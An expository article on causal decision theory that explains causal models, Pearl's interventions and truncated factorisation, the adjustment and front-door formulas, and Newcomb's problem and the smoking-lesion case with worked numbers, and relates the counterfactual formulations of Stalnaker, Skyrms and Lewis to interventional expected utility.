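# Choosing an act by the difference it would make: causal models, interventions and causal decision theory

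## Acts, outcomes and causal models

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among the acts open to it, given its beliefs and desires. Most versions rate an act by its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability because the agent seldom knows which one will occur. Theorists disagree about which probability to use. It could be the probability one would give the outcome on learning that the agent performs the act. Causal decision theory instead uses the probability the outcome would have if something outside the situation set the act and everything that is not an effect of the act stayed the same.

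Philosophers developed causal decision theory in the 1970s and early 1980s. Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, gave one of its first published versions without using causal models, the diagrams and equations that scientists use to represent what depends on what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) traces those models from the biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s to the computer scientist Judea Pearl and to Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines. It credits Meek and Glymour with proposing in 1994 to combine the theory with the models by having an agent evaluate its act as if the act were an intervention, which sets one variable from outside. Understanding that proposal requires a little decision theory and a little causal modelling.

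### Expected utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student wondering whether to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort if he is going to pass, and also if he is going to fail, so he does better not to study whatever happens. It is easy to sense that this reasoning is mistaken, but a little harder to say why.

Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* assigns utilities and probabilities to the case. A utility is a number representing how much the agent wants an outcome, and the probabilities are the student's degrees of confidence.

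| | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | utility 1, probability 0.9 | utility −8, probability 0.1 |
| Does not study | utility 5, probability 0.2 | utility −2, probability 0.8 |

In each column the lower row has the higher utility, which is all the student noticed. He overlooked that studying moves probability from the right column to the left. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by how probable each outcome is if the agent performs the act:

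EU(act) = sum over states of P(state if act) × U(act and state)

This gives 1 × 0.9 + (−8) × 0.1 = 0.1 for studying and 5 × 0.2 + (−2) × 0.8 = −0.6 for not studying, so the student should study.

His argument appealed to dominance, the principle that an act is better if it has the better outcome in every state of the world. Dominance is reliable only if the states are independent of the acts, and independence can be probabilistic or causal. A state is probabilistically independent of an act if learning of the act would not change the state's probability, and causally independent if the act has no influence on it. Passing depends on studying in both senses, so the student is wrong on any theory. But when a state is causally independent of the act and probabilistically dependent on it, the word "if" in the formula can be read in two ways that give different numbers.

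### Newcomb's problem and the smoking case

The best known such case comes from the physicist William Newcomb, and the philosopher Robert Nozick brought it into print in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds a thousand dollars. The other is opaque and holds either a million dollars or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if the forecast was that the agent would take that box alone. The agent knows all this, but does not know what the forecast was. In dollars, the payoffs are:

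| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the opaque box only | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Takes both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Few people expect to meet such a predictor, but the second case has the same structure in a more ordinary setting. *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (Egan 2005) gives a standard wording. Susan is deciding whether to smoke. She knows that smoking and lung cancer are correlated, but only because some condition tends to cause both; among people with the condition, smokers get cancer no more often than non-smokers, and the same is true among people without it. She prefers smoking to not smoking, whether or not she is going to get cancer. Philosophers usually make the condition a "lesion" and call the case the Smoking Lesion, but this report uses a gene instead.

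The story's medical premise is false, since smoking does cause cancer. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* traces the story to the tobacco companies of the 1950s, which promoted the idea that a common genetic cause explained the cancer figures, hoping that people who believed it would keep smoking.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose performance would be the best news. On this view the agent should take only the opaque box, and Susan should not smoke.

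Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose an act by its effects and ignore anything the act is only evidence for. On this view, the agent should take both boxes, and Susan should smoke.

### The smoking case as a causal model

A causal model consists of a set of variables, together with equations or probabilities that specify how each variable depends on its direct causes. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, builds one for the smoking case, and the version here follows that construction with slightly different letters. There are four variables. G is 1 if the person has the gene and 0 otherwise, S is 1 if the person smokes, C is 1 if the person develops cancer, and U is the person's utility. Each has an equation:

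| Variable | Equation | What the last term stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Gene | G := f₁(ε₁) | whatever determines who has the gene, such as the parents' genes |
| Smoking | S := f₂(G, ε₂) | everything apart from the gene that bears on smoking |
| Cancer | C := f₃(G, ε₃) | everything apart from the gene that bears on cancer |
| Utility | U := f₄(S, C, ε₄) | other influences on utility, such as how much the person enjoys tobacco |

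The terms ε₁ to ε₄ are exogenous variables, which means that their causes lie outside the model. G, S, C and U are endogenous, which means that the equations determine them. The values of the exogenous variables determine the values of the endogenous ones, so a probability distribution over the exogenous variables gives one over all the variables in the model. Sjölander identifies an agent with one set of exogenous values, so that a population of agents is a distribution over such sets. The functions f₁ to f₄ can have any form.

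The sign := means that the equation runs one way only, with causes on the right and the effect on the left, whereas an ordinary algebraic equation can be read in both directions. Solving the second equation for G would let someone infer something about the gene from the smoking, but it would not give them a way to change the gene by smoking.

The model can be drawn as a graph, with an arrow from one variable to another whenever the first appears in the equation for the second. Here the arrows run from G to S, G to C, S to U and C to U. The stipulation that smoking is harmless means only that there is no arrow from S to C. (Sjölander's own model includes that arrow, to allow for some people in whom smoking does cause cancer.) The graph must contain no loops, so that no variable indirectly causes itself. It holds less information than the equations, since an arrow shows that one variable depends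 on another but not how.

Newcomb's problem has a similar fork. Facts about the agent before the choice influence both the forecast and the choice, and no arrow runs from the choice to the forecast, because the forecast came first. Which facts belong at the top of the fork is contested.

### The causal Markov condition

In the model above, the exogenous variables are statistically independent of one another. A modeller can reasonably assume this if every common cause has its own variable. Suppose stress makes people smoke and also raises their risk of cancer. Without its own variable, stress would be part of both ε₂ and ε₃, and the two would no longer be independent. The modeller can avoid this by adding a variable for stress, with arrows to S and C.

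Pearl and Verma proved in 1991 that any loop-free model of this kind whose exogenous variables are independent satisfies the causal Markov condition, which says that a variable, given its direct causes, is probabilistically independent of everything that is not its effect. In Susan's case the condition implies that, for someone who already knows whether she has the gene, her smoking carries no further information about cancer, as Egan's wording of the case requires. For someone who does not know whether she has the gene, her smoking is still bad news, because it is evidence that she has it.

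The condition has an equivalent form as a factorisation. The probability of any complete assignment of values is a product with one factor for each variable, namely its probability given its direct causes:

P(X₁, ..., Xₙ) = product over i of P(Xᵢ | direct causes of Xᵢ)

For the smoking case this becomes

P(G, S, C, U) = P(G) × P(S | G) × P(C | G) × P(U | S, C)

Each factor corresponds to one mechanism: how people get the gene, how the gene affects smoking, how the gene affects cancer, and how smoking and cancer affect wellbeing.

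The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists some ways the condition can fail. It fails for certain pairs of entangled particles in quantum physics, whose measured spins are correlated in a way that no local common cause can explain. It also fails if the variables overlap in content, as two sums do when they share a term, or if a variable is too coarse. The last failure is the most likely to matter for choices like Susan's. Suppose the gene comes in a mild and a severe form and the model records only whether it is present. Heavy smoking might then be evidence of the severe form, and so of cancer, even among people who all count as G = 1.

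Researchers also disagree about the status of the condition. Pearl regards large-scale systems as deterministic, and treats the condition as a sign that the modeller has included enough variables. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines treat it as an empirical assumption that very many systems satisfy, and add that anyone who trusts a randomised trial already relies on a special case of it. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has argued that it need not hold where causes are genuinely chancy, though Daniel Hausman and James Woodward have tried to defend it in those cases too.

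### Intervention

An intervention on a variable replaces its equation with a constant and leaves every other equation alone. For example, an intervention that makes Susan smoke replaces S := f₂(G, ε₂) with S := 1, which removes the arrow from G to S on the graph. The standard notation for this intervention, from Pearl, is do(S = 1).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal models uses a gas grill to show the difference between intervening and observing, without any probabilities. The knob determines the gas level, the gas level and the igniter determine the flame, and the flame determines how well done the meat is. Suppose the knob is on high and the meat comes out well done. If someone instead forces the flame to low by other means (the entry suggests kerosene and a match), the meat will be rare. The gas level will stay high because the flame no longer depends on it, so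 the low flame is not evidence about the knob. But a cook who sees a low flame in an undisturbed grill, and knows only that the igniter is on, should conclude that the knob is on low.

The second story is an instance of conditioning: the cook learns that something is so and revises all beliefs to fit, including beliefs about causes. For Susan's case the factorisation shows exactly where conditioning and intervention differ:

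P(G, C, U | S = 1) = P(G | S = 1) × P(C | G) × P(U | S = 1, C)

P(G, C, U | do(S = 1)) = P(G) × P(C | G) × P(U | S = 1, C)

The two lines differ only in their first factor. Conditioning on smoking raises the probability of the gene, which changes the probabilities of everything downstream of it, while intervening leaves the gene at its frequency in the population. The expression do(S = 1) is a label for a new distribution, which comes from the altered model. It looks like an event to condition on, but the original distribution contains no such event.

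A randomised trial comes close to a real-world intervention. Ordinarily a patient's education and insurance influence whether the patient takes a drug, but in the trial a coin flip decides. Woodward similarly understands an intervention as a causal process that works independently of the other variables in the model. David Lewis, one of the founders of CDT, instead described the variable as taking its new value by a small miracle. Neither account requires a person to be involved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* stresses that an intervention has no essential connection with human action, which leaves open whether a human choice, with its ordinary causes, ever counts as one.

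Two causal models can also assign the same probabilities but imply different effects of an intervention. In the lesion example, smoking might instead cause the lesion, which then causes cancer, so that the arrows form a chain from S through the lesion to C. Smoking and cancer are still correlated, and still independent once the lesion is known, so the chain can fit the same statistics as the fork. But not smoking would lower Susan's risk only under the chain. EDT uses only the statistics, so it recommends the same act under both models, whereas CDT also needs the arrows.

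### Counterfactuals about a particular case

A counterfactual states what would have happened in a particular case if a variable had taken another value. *Structural counterfactuals* (Pearl, 2013) introduces the subject with two sentences that go back to the philosopher Ernest Adams. Most people accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", but hardly anyone accepts "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have". To judge the first, we keep the known fact that someone killed Kennedy and suppose that it wasn't Oswald. To judge the second, we have to imagine history running again with Oswald not shooting, which leaves open whether Kennedy dies.

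Pearl's procedure for the second kind of sentence has three steps, which he calls abduction, action and prediction. Abduction revises the probabilities of the exogenous variables in light of what actually happened. Action replaces the equation for the variable in the "if" clause with a constant. Prediction recomputes the outcome from the new equations and the revised probabilities.

An example needs only two variables. Ted worked with asbestos and developed lung cancer. Would he have escaped it without the exposure? Let X be 1 if a person has been exposed, and L be 1 if that person develops lung cancer. The exogenous term for L is a pair of numbers (u₁, u₂), the first of which gives the result with exposure and the second the result without:

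L := X × u₁ + (1 − X) × u₂

Each number is 0 or 1, so people come in four types. Suppose that 11% of exposed people like Ted and 6% of unexposed ones get lung cancer, and that a person's type is independent of exposure. Many distributions over the four types would produce those figures, and the last two columns give the extremes.

| Type | (u₁, u₂) | First distribution | Second distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
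| Doomed: cancer either way | (1, 1) | 0.06 | 0 |
| Immune: no cancer either way | (0, 0) | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Sensitive: cancer only if exposed | (1, 0) | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Reverse: cancer only if not exposed | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.06 |

In the first step, we infer from X = 1 and L = 1 that Ted's u₁ must be 1 and that he is either doomed or sensitive. In the second, we replace the equation for X with X := 0. In the third, we compute L, which now equals u₂ and so is 1 if he is doomed and 0 if he is sensitive. The probability that he would have escaped is therefore the share of sensitive people among those who are doomed or sensitive, which is 0.05 / 0.11, or about 0.45, under the first distribution and 1 under the second.

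The 11% and 6% figures cannot narrow that range. The graph and the probabilities are enough to work out the effect of an intervention here, but the counterfactual about Ted also depends on how the types are distributed. This difference could matter to Ted in an American court, where he would have to show that, more likely than not, he would have stayed healthy without the exposure.

In the three-step procedure, the evidence comes before the intervention because it is about the actual world, where nobody intervened. Reversing the order changes the question. If a doctor gives a patient a drug, by intervention, and then sees that she has not recovered, the probability that she recovered, given both facts, is trivially zero. If instead a patient did not recover and nobody knows whether she had the drug, we can still ask whether she would have recovered with it. Her failure to recover is some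 evidence that she went without the drug and some evidence that her immune system is weak, and a good answer has to use both.

### Three questions about one act

We can now ask three questions about Susan's smoking. The first is how likely cancer is given the evidence that she smokes, which is the probability of cancer given S = 1. The second is how likely cancer would be if something outside the model made her smoke, which is the probability of cancer under do(S = 1). The third is whether, given that she has smoked and developed cancer, she would have avoided it if she had not smoked.

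In her model, the three questions have different answers. Smoking indicates a higher risk of cancer, but intervening to set it does not change the risk. For the third question, the evidence makes the gene more probable and restricts ε₃ to values consistent with cancer. The equation for S then becomes S := 0. Since S does not appear in the equation for C, she would certainly still have had cancer.

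In Ted's model, by contrast, nothing causes both the exposure and the cancer, so the first two questions have the same answer, 11% with exposure and 6% without. Only the third question is hard, because its answer could be anywhere from 0.45 to 1.

EDT rates acts by answers to the first question and CDT by answers to the second. In Sjölander's formulation, an EDT agent maximises average utility among those who perform the act, and a CDT agent maximises the average utility that would result if an intervention imposed the act on everyone. A randomised trial can supply the second average. Often no trial can answer the third question. Pearl points out that no experiment can measure what fraction of the patients who recovered under a treatment would have stayed ill without it, because nobody can both treat a patient and leave the same patient untreated.

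## Computing what an act would bring about

Susan now has two different probabilities of cancer, one from conditioning and one from intervening. To turn either of them into advice about smoking, she has to work out expected utilities. Let x be an act, y a possible result, and V(x, y) the value of doing x and getting y. Stern, in *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, gives the average that an EDT agent maximises:

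conditional expected utility of x = sum over y of P(y | x) × V(x, y)

A CDT agent can keep this formula and replace only the probability:

interventional expected utility of x = sum over y of P(y | do(x)) × V(x, y)

Pearl (2021), in *Causation and Decision Theory*, gives a version of the interventional formula and argues that the conditional one leads to absurd advice. Patients who followed it would avoid the doctor, because people who see doctors are more likely to be seriously ill, and anyone worried about a storm would tamper with the barometer. The doctor example is a little unfair to EDT, because a patient who already knows her symptoms may learn nothing more about her health from the fact that she is making an appointment. Pearl also writes that causal models have settled the debate, but they settle only how to compute the interventional average. An EDT agent can accept that computation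 and still choose by the conditional average.

### Deleting one factor

An intervention that sets the variable Xᵢ to x deletes the factor for Xᵢ from the model's factorisation and keeps all the others:

P(x₁, ..., xₙ | do(Xᵢ = x)) = product over j ≠ i of P(xⱼ | direct causes of Xⱼ)

This holds for assignments in which Xᵢ equals x, and all other assignments get probability 0. To find P(y | do(x)), we add up the new probabilities of the assignments that include y.

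The formula is Pearl's truncated factorisation. *Causality and Generalizability* (2021) notes that it has counterparts in other frameworks, called the G-computation formula and the manipulation theorem. Pearl (2013), in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, first published in 1994, expresses the same step as dividing the original probability of each assignment that fits the act by the factor to be deleted.

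To illustrate with Susan's case, suppose half the population has the gene. The smoking rate is 80% among people with the gene and 20% among people without it. Cancer develops in 50% of people with the gene and 5% of people without it, whether or not they smoke. The table lists the four kinds of smoker.

| Gene | Cancer | Original probability | Conditional on S = 1 | Under do(S = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
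| Yes | Yes | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Yes | No | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| No | Yes | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.025 |
| No | No | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.095 | 0.19 | 0.475 |

Conditioning divides every row by 0.5, the share of smokers in the population. The rows keep their proportions, so people with the gene still account for 80% of the probability. Intervening divides the rows with the gene by 0.8 and the rows without it by 0.2, which removes the gene's influence on who smokes and returns the share with the gene to half.

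For smoking, adding the two cancer rows gives a probability of cancer of 0.41 by conditioning and 0.275 by intervening. The same steps for not smoking give 0.14 and 0.275. Suppose that smoking is worth 5 to Susan, cancer is worth −100, and the two values add.

| | Smoke | Do not smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional expected utility | 5 − 0.41 × 100 = −36 | −0.14 × 100 = −14 |
| Interventional expected utility | 5 − 0.275 × 100 = −22.5 | −0.275 × 100 = −27.5 |

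Conditioning favours not smoking by 22, while intervening favours smoking by 5, the utility she gets from smoking. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) uses the same utilities with different probabilities. Conditioning then gives −60 for smoking and −26 for not smoking, and intervening again favours smoking.

The interventional average does not depend on how often people with and without the gene smoke, because those figures belong to the deleted factor. Suppose the gene had a much weaker influence, so that 55% of people with it smoked and 45% of people without it. The interventional averages would stay the same, but the conditional ones would become −24.75 for smoking and −25.25 for not smoking, so EDT would recommend smoking too. A common cause therefore makes the two theories disagree only if the act is strong enough evidence of the bad outcome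 to outweigh its benefit to the agent.

### Adjusting for a common cause

Often an agent has no complete model but does have records of the act, the outcome and their common cause. These can be enough. As Pearl shows, once we know the values of an act's direct causes, it makes no difference to our other predictions whether someone set the act from outside or we merely observed it. So we can look up how people fare within each group that shares a value of the common cause, and then average over the groups. If Z is the common cause,

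P(y | do(x)) = sum over z of P(y | x, z) × P(z)

This is the adjustment formula. Ordinary conditioning, written in the same way, is

P(y | x) = sum over z of P(y | x, z) × P(z | x)

Adjustment differs from conditioning only in that it weights each group by its share in the whole population, rather than its share among people who perform the act. The full set of the act's direct causes is always a valid choice of Z, provided the outcome is not one of them. In Ted's case there is no common cause, so there is nothing to adjust for.

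Adjusting for the wrong variable can reverse the advice. Lattimore and Rohde (2019), in *Replacing the do-calculus with Bayes rule*, use invented data on 850 patients, two treatments and a third variable Z:

| | Good outcome with treatment 0 | Good outcome with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Z = 0 | 50 of 200 (25%) | 180 of 360 (50%) |
| Z = 1 | 200 of 250 (80%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| All patients | 250 of 450 (56%) | 216 of 400 (54%) |

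Treatment 1 does better in each group but slightly worse overall, a pattern known as Simpson's paradox. If Z is a common cause of treatment and outcome, such as how ill the patient was beforehand, we should adjust for it. The probability of a good outcome is then about 0.44 under do(treatment 0) and 0.64 under do(treatment 1), so treatment 1 is better. But the treatment might instead change Z, which then affects the outcome. In that case the change in Z is part of the treatment's effect and adjusting would remove it, so the right figures are the overall ones, which favour treatment 0. The data are the same in both cases, so the doctor needs the causal graph as well to choose the better treatment.

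### Newcomb's problem in numbers

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, put the agent's predisposition to take one box or two at the top of the fork in Newcomb's problem. Their predictor has been right in 99% of previous cases. If we take that to mean 99% for each choice, conditioning gives, in dollars:

Opaque box only: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

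Both boxes: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000

Intervening deletes the factor for the choice. The prediction does not depend on the choice, so the probability that the opaque box is full is the same for both acts. If we call it q, the averages are:

Opaque box only: q × 1,000,000

Both boxes: q × 1,001,000 + (1 − q) × 1,000 = q × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Taking both boxes comes out ahead by 1,000 whatever q is, so the agent can decide without knowing it.

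Topper notes that an agent who reliably follows CDT should expect the predictor to have foreseen that she would take both boxes, which makes q equal to 0.01. Taking both boxes is then worth 11,000, whether calculated by conditioning or by intervening. Taking only the opaque box is worth 990,000 by conditioning, because an agent who does so probably finds a million in it. It is worth only 10,000 by intervening, because the box is probably empty and would stay empty if she took it alone.

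These results depend on drawing the arrows correctly. MacDermott and colleagues also show a simpler graph with no predisposition and an arrow from the choice to the prediction. This graph represents the correlation, but its arrow is not causal. If someone mistook it for a causal arrow and deleted the factor for the choice, the prediction would still vary with the choice, and "intervening" would again give 990,000 and 11,000.

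### The intervention as a variable

In Pearl's notation, do(x) is an instruction to alter the model. Meek and Glymour, in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), represent an intervention as an event inside an enlarged model and condition on it in the ordinary way. They argue that much of the debate between CDT and EDT is misplaced, because it depends on whether we condition on an event or on an action to bring that event about. According to Stern, this approach is attractive because, by treating the options as interventions, a causal decision theorist can keep the conditional formula and the idea that one should choose the option that is evidence for the best outcome.

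For Susan, the enlarged model has a new variable I with three values: idle, smoke and abstain. It has an arrow to S and no causes of its own in the model. When I is idle, the gene influences smoking as before. When I is "smoke", S is 1 whether or not she has the gene, and when I is "abstain", S is 0. The model factorises as

P(I, G, S, C) = P(I) × P(G) × P(S | G, I) × P(C | G)

Conditioning on I = smoke means dividing by P(I = smoke), which cancels the first factor. The third factor is 1 if she smokes and 0 otherwise. This leaves P(G) × P(C | G), the same product that truncated factorisation gives, so the probability of cancer is again 0.275 and the expected utilities are −22.5 and −27.5. In Newcomb's problem, conditioning on a variable with an arrow to the choice likewise leaves the probability of a full box at q, and taking both boxes still gains 1,000.

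This works because I provides no evidence about the gene. The only path between them runs through S, which is an effect of both, and two independent causes of the same effect provide no evidence about each other until one learns something about the effect. Stern therefore adds the condition that the agent does not already know whether she will smoke.

Pearl's 1994 paper contains both notations. It defines the effect of do(x) as the result of conditioning on an added variable whose values are "idle" and do(x), and notes that the prior probabilities of those values can be anything, since they cancel. Dawid (2014), in *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective*, uses a very similar variable but gives it no probabilities. His variable only labels whether the data are produced with nobody interfering or with someone imposing one treatment or the other, so he doesn't have to ask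 how likely Susan is to intervene on herself.

So for a simple case the choice of notation is a matter of convenience, as long as the agent is certain of the model. Meek and Glymour's version does make it easier to see the assumption that Susan's actual choice is an event of the kind represented by I.

### What the agent has to know

Dawid considers someone with a headache who is deciding whether to take two aspirins. To decide, the person needs only two probability distributions over how long the headache will last, one for taking the aspirins and one for not taking them, and a measure of how bad a headache of each length would be. The person does not need to know how the time this particular headache would last with the aspirins is related to the time it would last without them.

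The most direct way to estimate the two distributions is a randomised trial. MacDermott and colleagues describe one for decision problems in general, in which an experimenter finds similar agents facing the same problem, assigns them acts at random, and records what each agent observes and how well it does. The assignment has to come from outside the system. In a trial of Newcomb's problem, a predictor who could foresee the assignments would fill the boxes to match, and the trial would reproduce the correlation it was supposed to break. An EDT agent only needs to watch similar agents choose.

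Without a trial, the agent has to rely on records of what people chose to do. Dawid's headache sufferer could use past aspirin-takers as a guide only if they resembled both the sufferer and the people who took nothing in everything else that affects recovery. That condition fails if people took aspirin only for really bad headaches. The adjustment formula can correct for the difference if the agent knows enough of the graph to choose the right variables, has records of those variables, and has some cases of each act in every group. If everyone with the gene smoked, the agent could not learn from any records how people with the gene fare when they abstain.

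### When nobody has measured the common cause

Suppose now that nobody can test for the gene. This does not matter if Susan is certain that smoking is harmless. An intervention can change only the effects of the act, and she is certain that cancer is not one of them, so her probability of cancer under either act is the population's overall rate, 0.275.

If she is not certain which causal model is correct, she can't tell from the statistics whether to smoke. She knows that half the population smokes, and that 41% of smokers and 14% of non-smokers get cancer. These figures would arise if smoking were harmless and a gene strongly promoted both smoking and cancer. She should then smoke, because smoking has an expected utility of −22.5, against −27.5 for abstaining. The same figures would also arise if smoking caused cancer and there were no such gene. In that case intervening and conditioning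 agree, and she should abstain, because abstaining has an expected utility of −14, against −36 for smoking.

Pearl states that no general method can compute the effect of an act from observed probabilities when the act may influence the outcome directly and an unobserved variable influences both. One can still calculate upper and lower bounds on the effect. In Susan's case, smokers who get cancer make up 20.5% of the population. Half the population does not smoke, and if they were made to smoke, anywhere from none to all of them might get cancer. The probability of cancer under do(S = 1) is therefore between 0.205 and 0.705. By the same reasoning, it is between 0.07 and 0.57 under do(S = 0). The expected utility is between −65.5 and −15.5 for smoking and between −57 and −7 for abstaining. Because these ranges overlap, Susan cannot determine from the bounds alone which act is better.

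Collecting more data of the same kind would not help. Lattimore and Rohde show that an agent with prior beliefs about the hidden cause can still compute an answer by ordinary Bayesian updating, but that the answer depends on those beliefs however large the sample is, and in the worst case the data add nothing.

Measuring a different variable sometimes does help. Pearl's example is the amount of tar in a person's lungs. Suppose smoking affects cancer only through tar, and the gene affects tar only through smoking. Then nothing confounds smoking and tar, so we can read the effect of smoking on tar directly from the records. The gene does confound tar and cancer, but only by way of smoking, so we can find the effect of tar on cancer by adjusting for smoking. Putting the two steps together gives the front-door formula, where z is the amount of tar and x′ ranges over smoking and not smoking:

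P(y | do(x)) = sum over z of P(z | x) × [sum over x′ of P(y | x′, z) × P(x′)]

If smoking is harmless, the records will show that tar makes no difference to cancer among smokers or among non-smokers. The sum in brackets is then 0.41 × 0.5 + 0.14 × 0.5 = 0.275 for every amount of tar, so the probability of cancer is 0.275 whether Susan smokes or not. She gets the right answer without anyone testing for the gene, but she has to assume that smoking can cause cancer only through tar, and she cannot confirm that from the records.

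## The same idea in earlier causal decision theory

The founders of CDT, who did not have do(x), expressed what would follow from an act mostly with counterfactuals. Their formulas look quite different from the interventional average, but in ordinary cases they give the same numbers.

### Probabilities of counterfactuals

The first formula is in a letter of May 1972. Stalnaker (1980), in *Letter to David Lewis*, had just come across Newcomb's problem, and suggested replacing the conditional probability in expected utility with the probability of a counterfactual. If A > S stands for "if I did A, S would obtain", the formula is

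U(A) = sum over S of P(A > S) × V(A, S)

Stalnaker's reason was that deliberation compares what will happen if I do one thing with what would happen if I did another. An act may be evidence for a good state without contributing to it, and he thought it foolish to count that evidence as a reason to perform the act.

In Newcomb's problem the forecast has already been made, so the counterfactuals "if I took one box, the opaque box would be full" and "if I took both, the opaque box would be full" have the same probability, q. Taking both boxes therefore has an expected value 1,000 higher than taking one, as it does under intervention. Stalnaker adds that someone who has taken both boxes should bet that she has missed the million, whereas if she had taken one, she should have bet that she had won it. Choosing differently would have changed the fair odds on that bet, but not the contents of the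 box.

Gibbard and Harper developed and published this proposal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they called the conditional average an act's "value", meaning its value as news, and the counterfactual average its "utility", meaning its effectiveness in achieving the agent's goals.

In a causal model, A > S is true in a given setting of the exogenous variables if an intervention that sets the act to A yields S. The probability of A > S is the total probability of the settings in which it is true, which is P(S | do(A)). Stalnaker's average therefore equals the interventional average.

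Ordinary English is less strict about how counterfactuals are read. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow imagines someone who took both boxes in front of a perfect predictor and left with a thousand dollars. Many people can hear a true reading of "if you had taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen it, and you would have a million", and also of "if you had taken one box, the forecast would still have been two, and you would have nothing". On the first reading, we reason back from the act to its causes, and if we use that reading in Stalnaker's formula, it recommends taking one box. In *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, Dorst argues that people drawn to Gibbard and Harper's approach must either accept a theory much closer to EDT than it first appears or stop explaining CDT by counterfactuals.

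Gallow answers that causal decision theorists intend the second reading, which holds fixed everything except the choice and what the choice influences. An intervention holds the same things fixed, so it removes the ambiguity, but an EDT agent can still ask why deliberation should use this reading.

### Factors outside the agent's influence

Stalnaker's formula also works only if there is a definite fact about what each act would lead to. Gallow gives the example of a bet that costs $100 and pays back $1 if a coin lands heads. Suppose it is true neither that the coin would land heads if you took the bet nor that it would land tails. Then both counterfactuals have probability zero, so the bet has an expected utility of zero and the formula permits you to take it.

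Brian Skyrms's version, from 1980, avoids this. Let K be a full specification of the factors the agent cannot influence, and C a specification of factors she may be able to influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the formula as

U(A) = sum over K of P(K) × [sum over C of P(C | K and A) × V(A, C, K)]

The coin no longer causes difficulty, because the probability of heads given the bet is one half whatever K is, so the bet is worth −$99.50. In Newcomb's problem, K includes the contents of the opaque box, and the two possibilities again have weights q and 1 − q.

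Skyrms's formula is the adjustment formula with utilities added. In Susan's case, K can represent whether she has the gene. Smoking is worth −45 to her if she has it and 0 if she does not. Each case has probability one half, so smoking is worth −22.5 on average. Abstaining is worth −50 if she has the gene and −5 if she does not, or −27.5 on average. These averages equal the interventional figures given earlier.

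David Lewis's version, from 1981, puts more into K. A dependency hypothesis specifies how everything the agent cares about does and does not depend on her present acts, and the formula is

U(A) = sum over K of P(K) × V(A, K)

where V(A, K) is the average value of the possible worlds in which she does A and K is true. In Newcomb's problem there are two hypotheses to consider, one for each column of the payoff table. An EDT agent could use the same two hypotheses, but would weight them by P(K | A), their probability given the act. Lewis uses P(K), so an act gets no credit for indicating a favourable hypothesis.

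Both formulas depend on a correct list of K's. If Susan left out the gene and lumped all her circumstances into a single K, Skyrms's formula would reduce to the conditional average, and smoking would be worth −36. Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, reports a test from Allan Gibbard for the simplest kind of decision table. The agent must be certain that the states in the columns do not depend counterfactually on what she does. She must also be certain which of the outcomes she cares about would accompany each act in each state. The two forecasts in Newcomb's problem pass this test, but the student's columns, "passes" and "fails", do not.

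### From dependency hypotheses to interventions

The link between Lewis's sum and the interventional formula is easiest to derive in a model made of equations. Let x be an act, Y the outcome, and u one setting of all the exogenous variables. Yₓ(u) is the value of Y that results from u when we replace the equation for the act with the constant x. Because the model has no loops, each act has exactly one such value.

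A single setting u, together with the equations, therefore determines what would follow from every act open to the agent, as a dependency hypothesis does in Lewis's theory. Settings that give the same result for every act belong to the same hypothesis, so we can group them and call each group K. Ted's example had four such groups: doomed, immune, sensitive and reverse.

The derivation then takes four steps.

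1. P(y | do(x)) is the sum of P(u) over the settings in which Yₓ(u) = y.
2. Substituting this into the interventional formula gives the sum over u of P(u) × V(x, Yₓ(u)).
3. All the settings in a group K give the same outcome, Yₓ(K), so the sum becomes the sum over K of P(K) × V(x, Yₓ(K)).
4. In every world where the agent does x and K is true, the outcome is Yₓ(K). Lewis's V(x, K) is therefore V(x, Yₓ(K)), and the sum in step 3 is Lewis's.

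The derivation assumes that the agent is certain of the equations and cares only about the act and the outcome, that choosing an act has the same consequences as an intervention that imposes it, and that every combination of an act with a K has positive probability. If a combination had zero probability, V(x, K) would be undefined for it, because there would be nothing to average over. The exogenous variables need not be independent of one another.

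The last assumption explains why we group the settings. A complete setting for Susan includes ε₂, which together with the gene determines whether she will smoke. So a complete setting is compatible with only one of her acts, and Lewis's formula has no value for the other. The groups usually avoid this problem because they specify what would follow from smoking and from abstaining, but not which she will do. Lewis was aware of the problem and, as Gallow reports, held that a rational agent never lowers the probability of an act combined with a dependency hypothesis to zero. The interventional formula doesn't need this assumption, because it takes the outcome from the altered model.

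Lewis's hypotheses also contain more detail than the choice requires. Both distributions that fitted Ted's figures give the same expected utilities, so an agent in Ted's position could choose without knowing how probable each dependency hypothesis is. Stern uses Lewis's formula differently, with rival causal models as the hypotheses.

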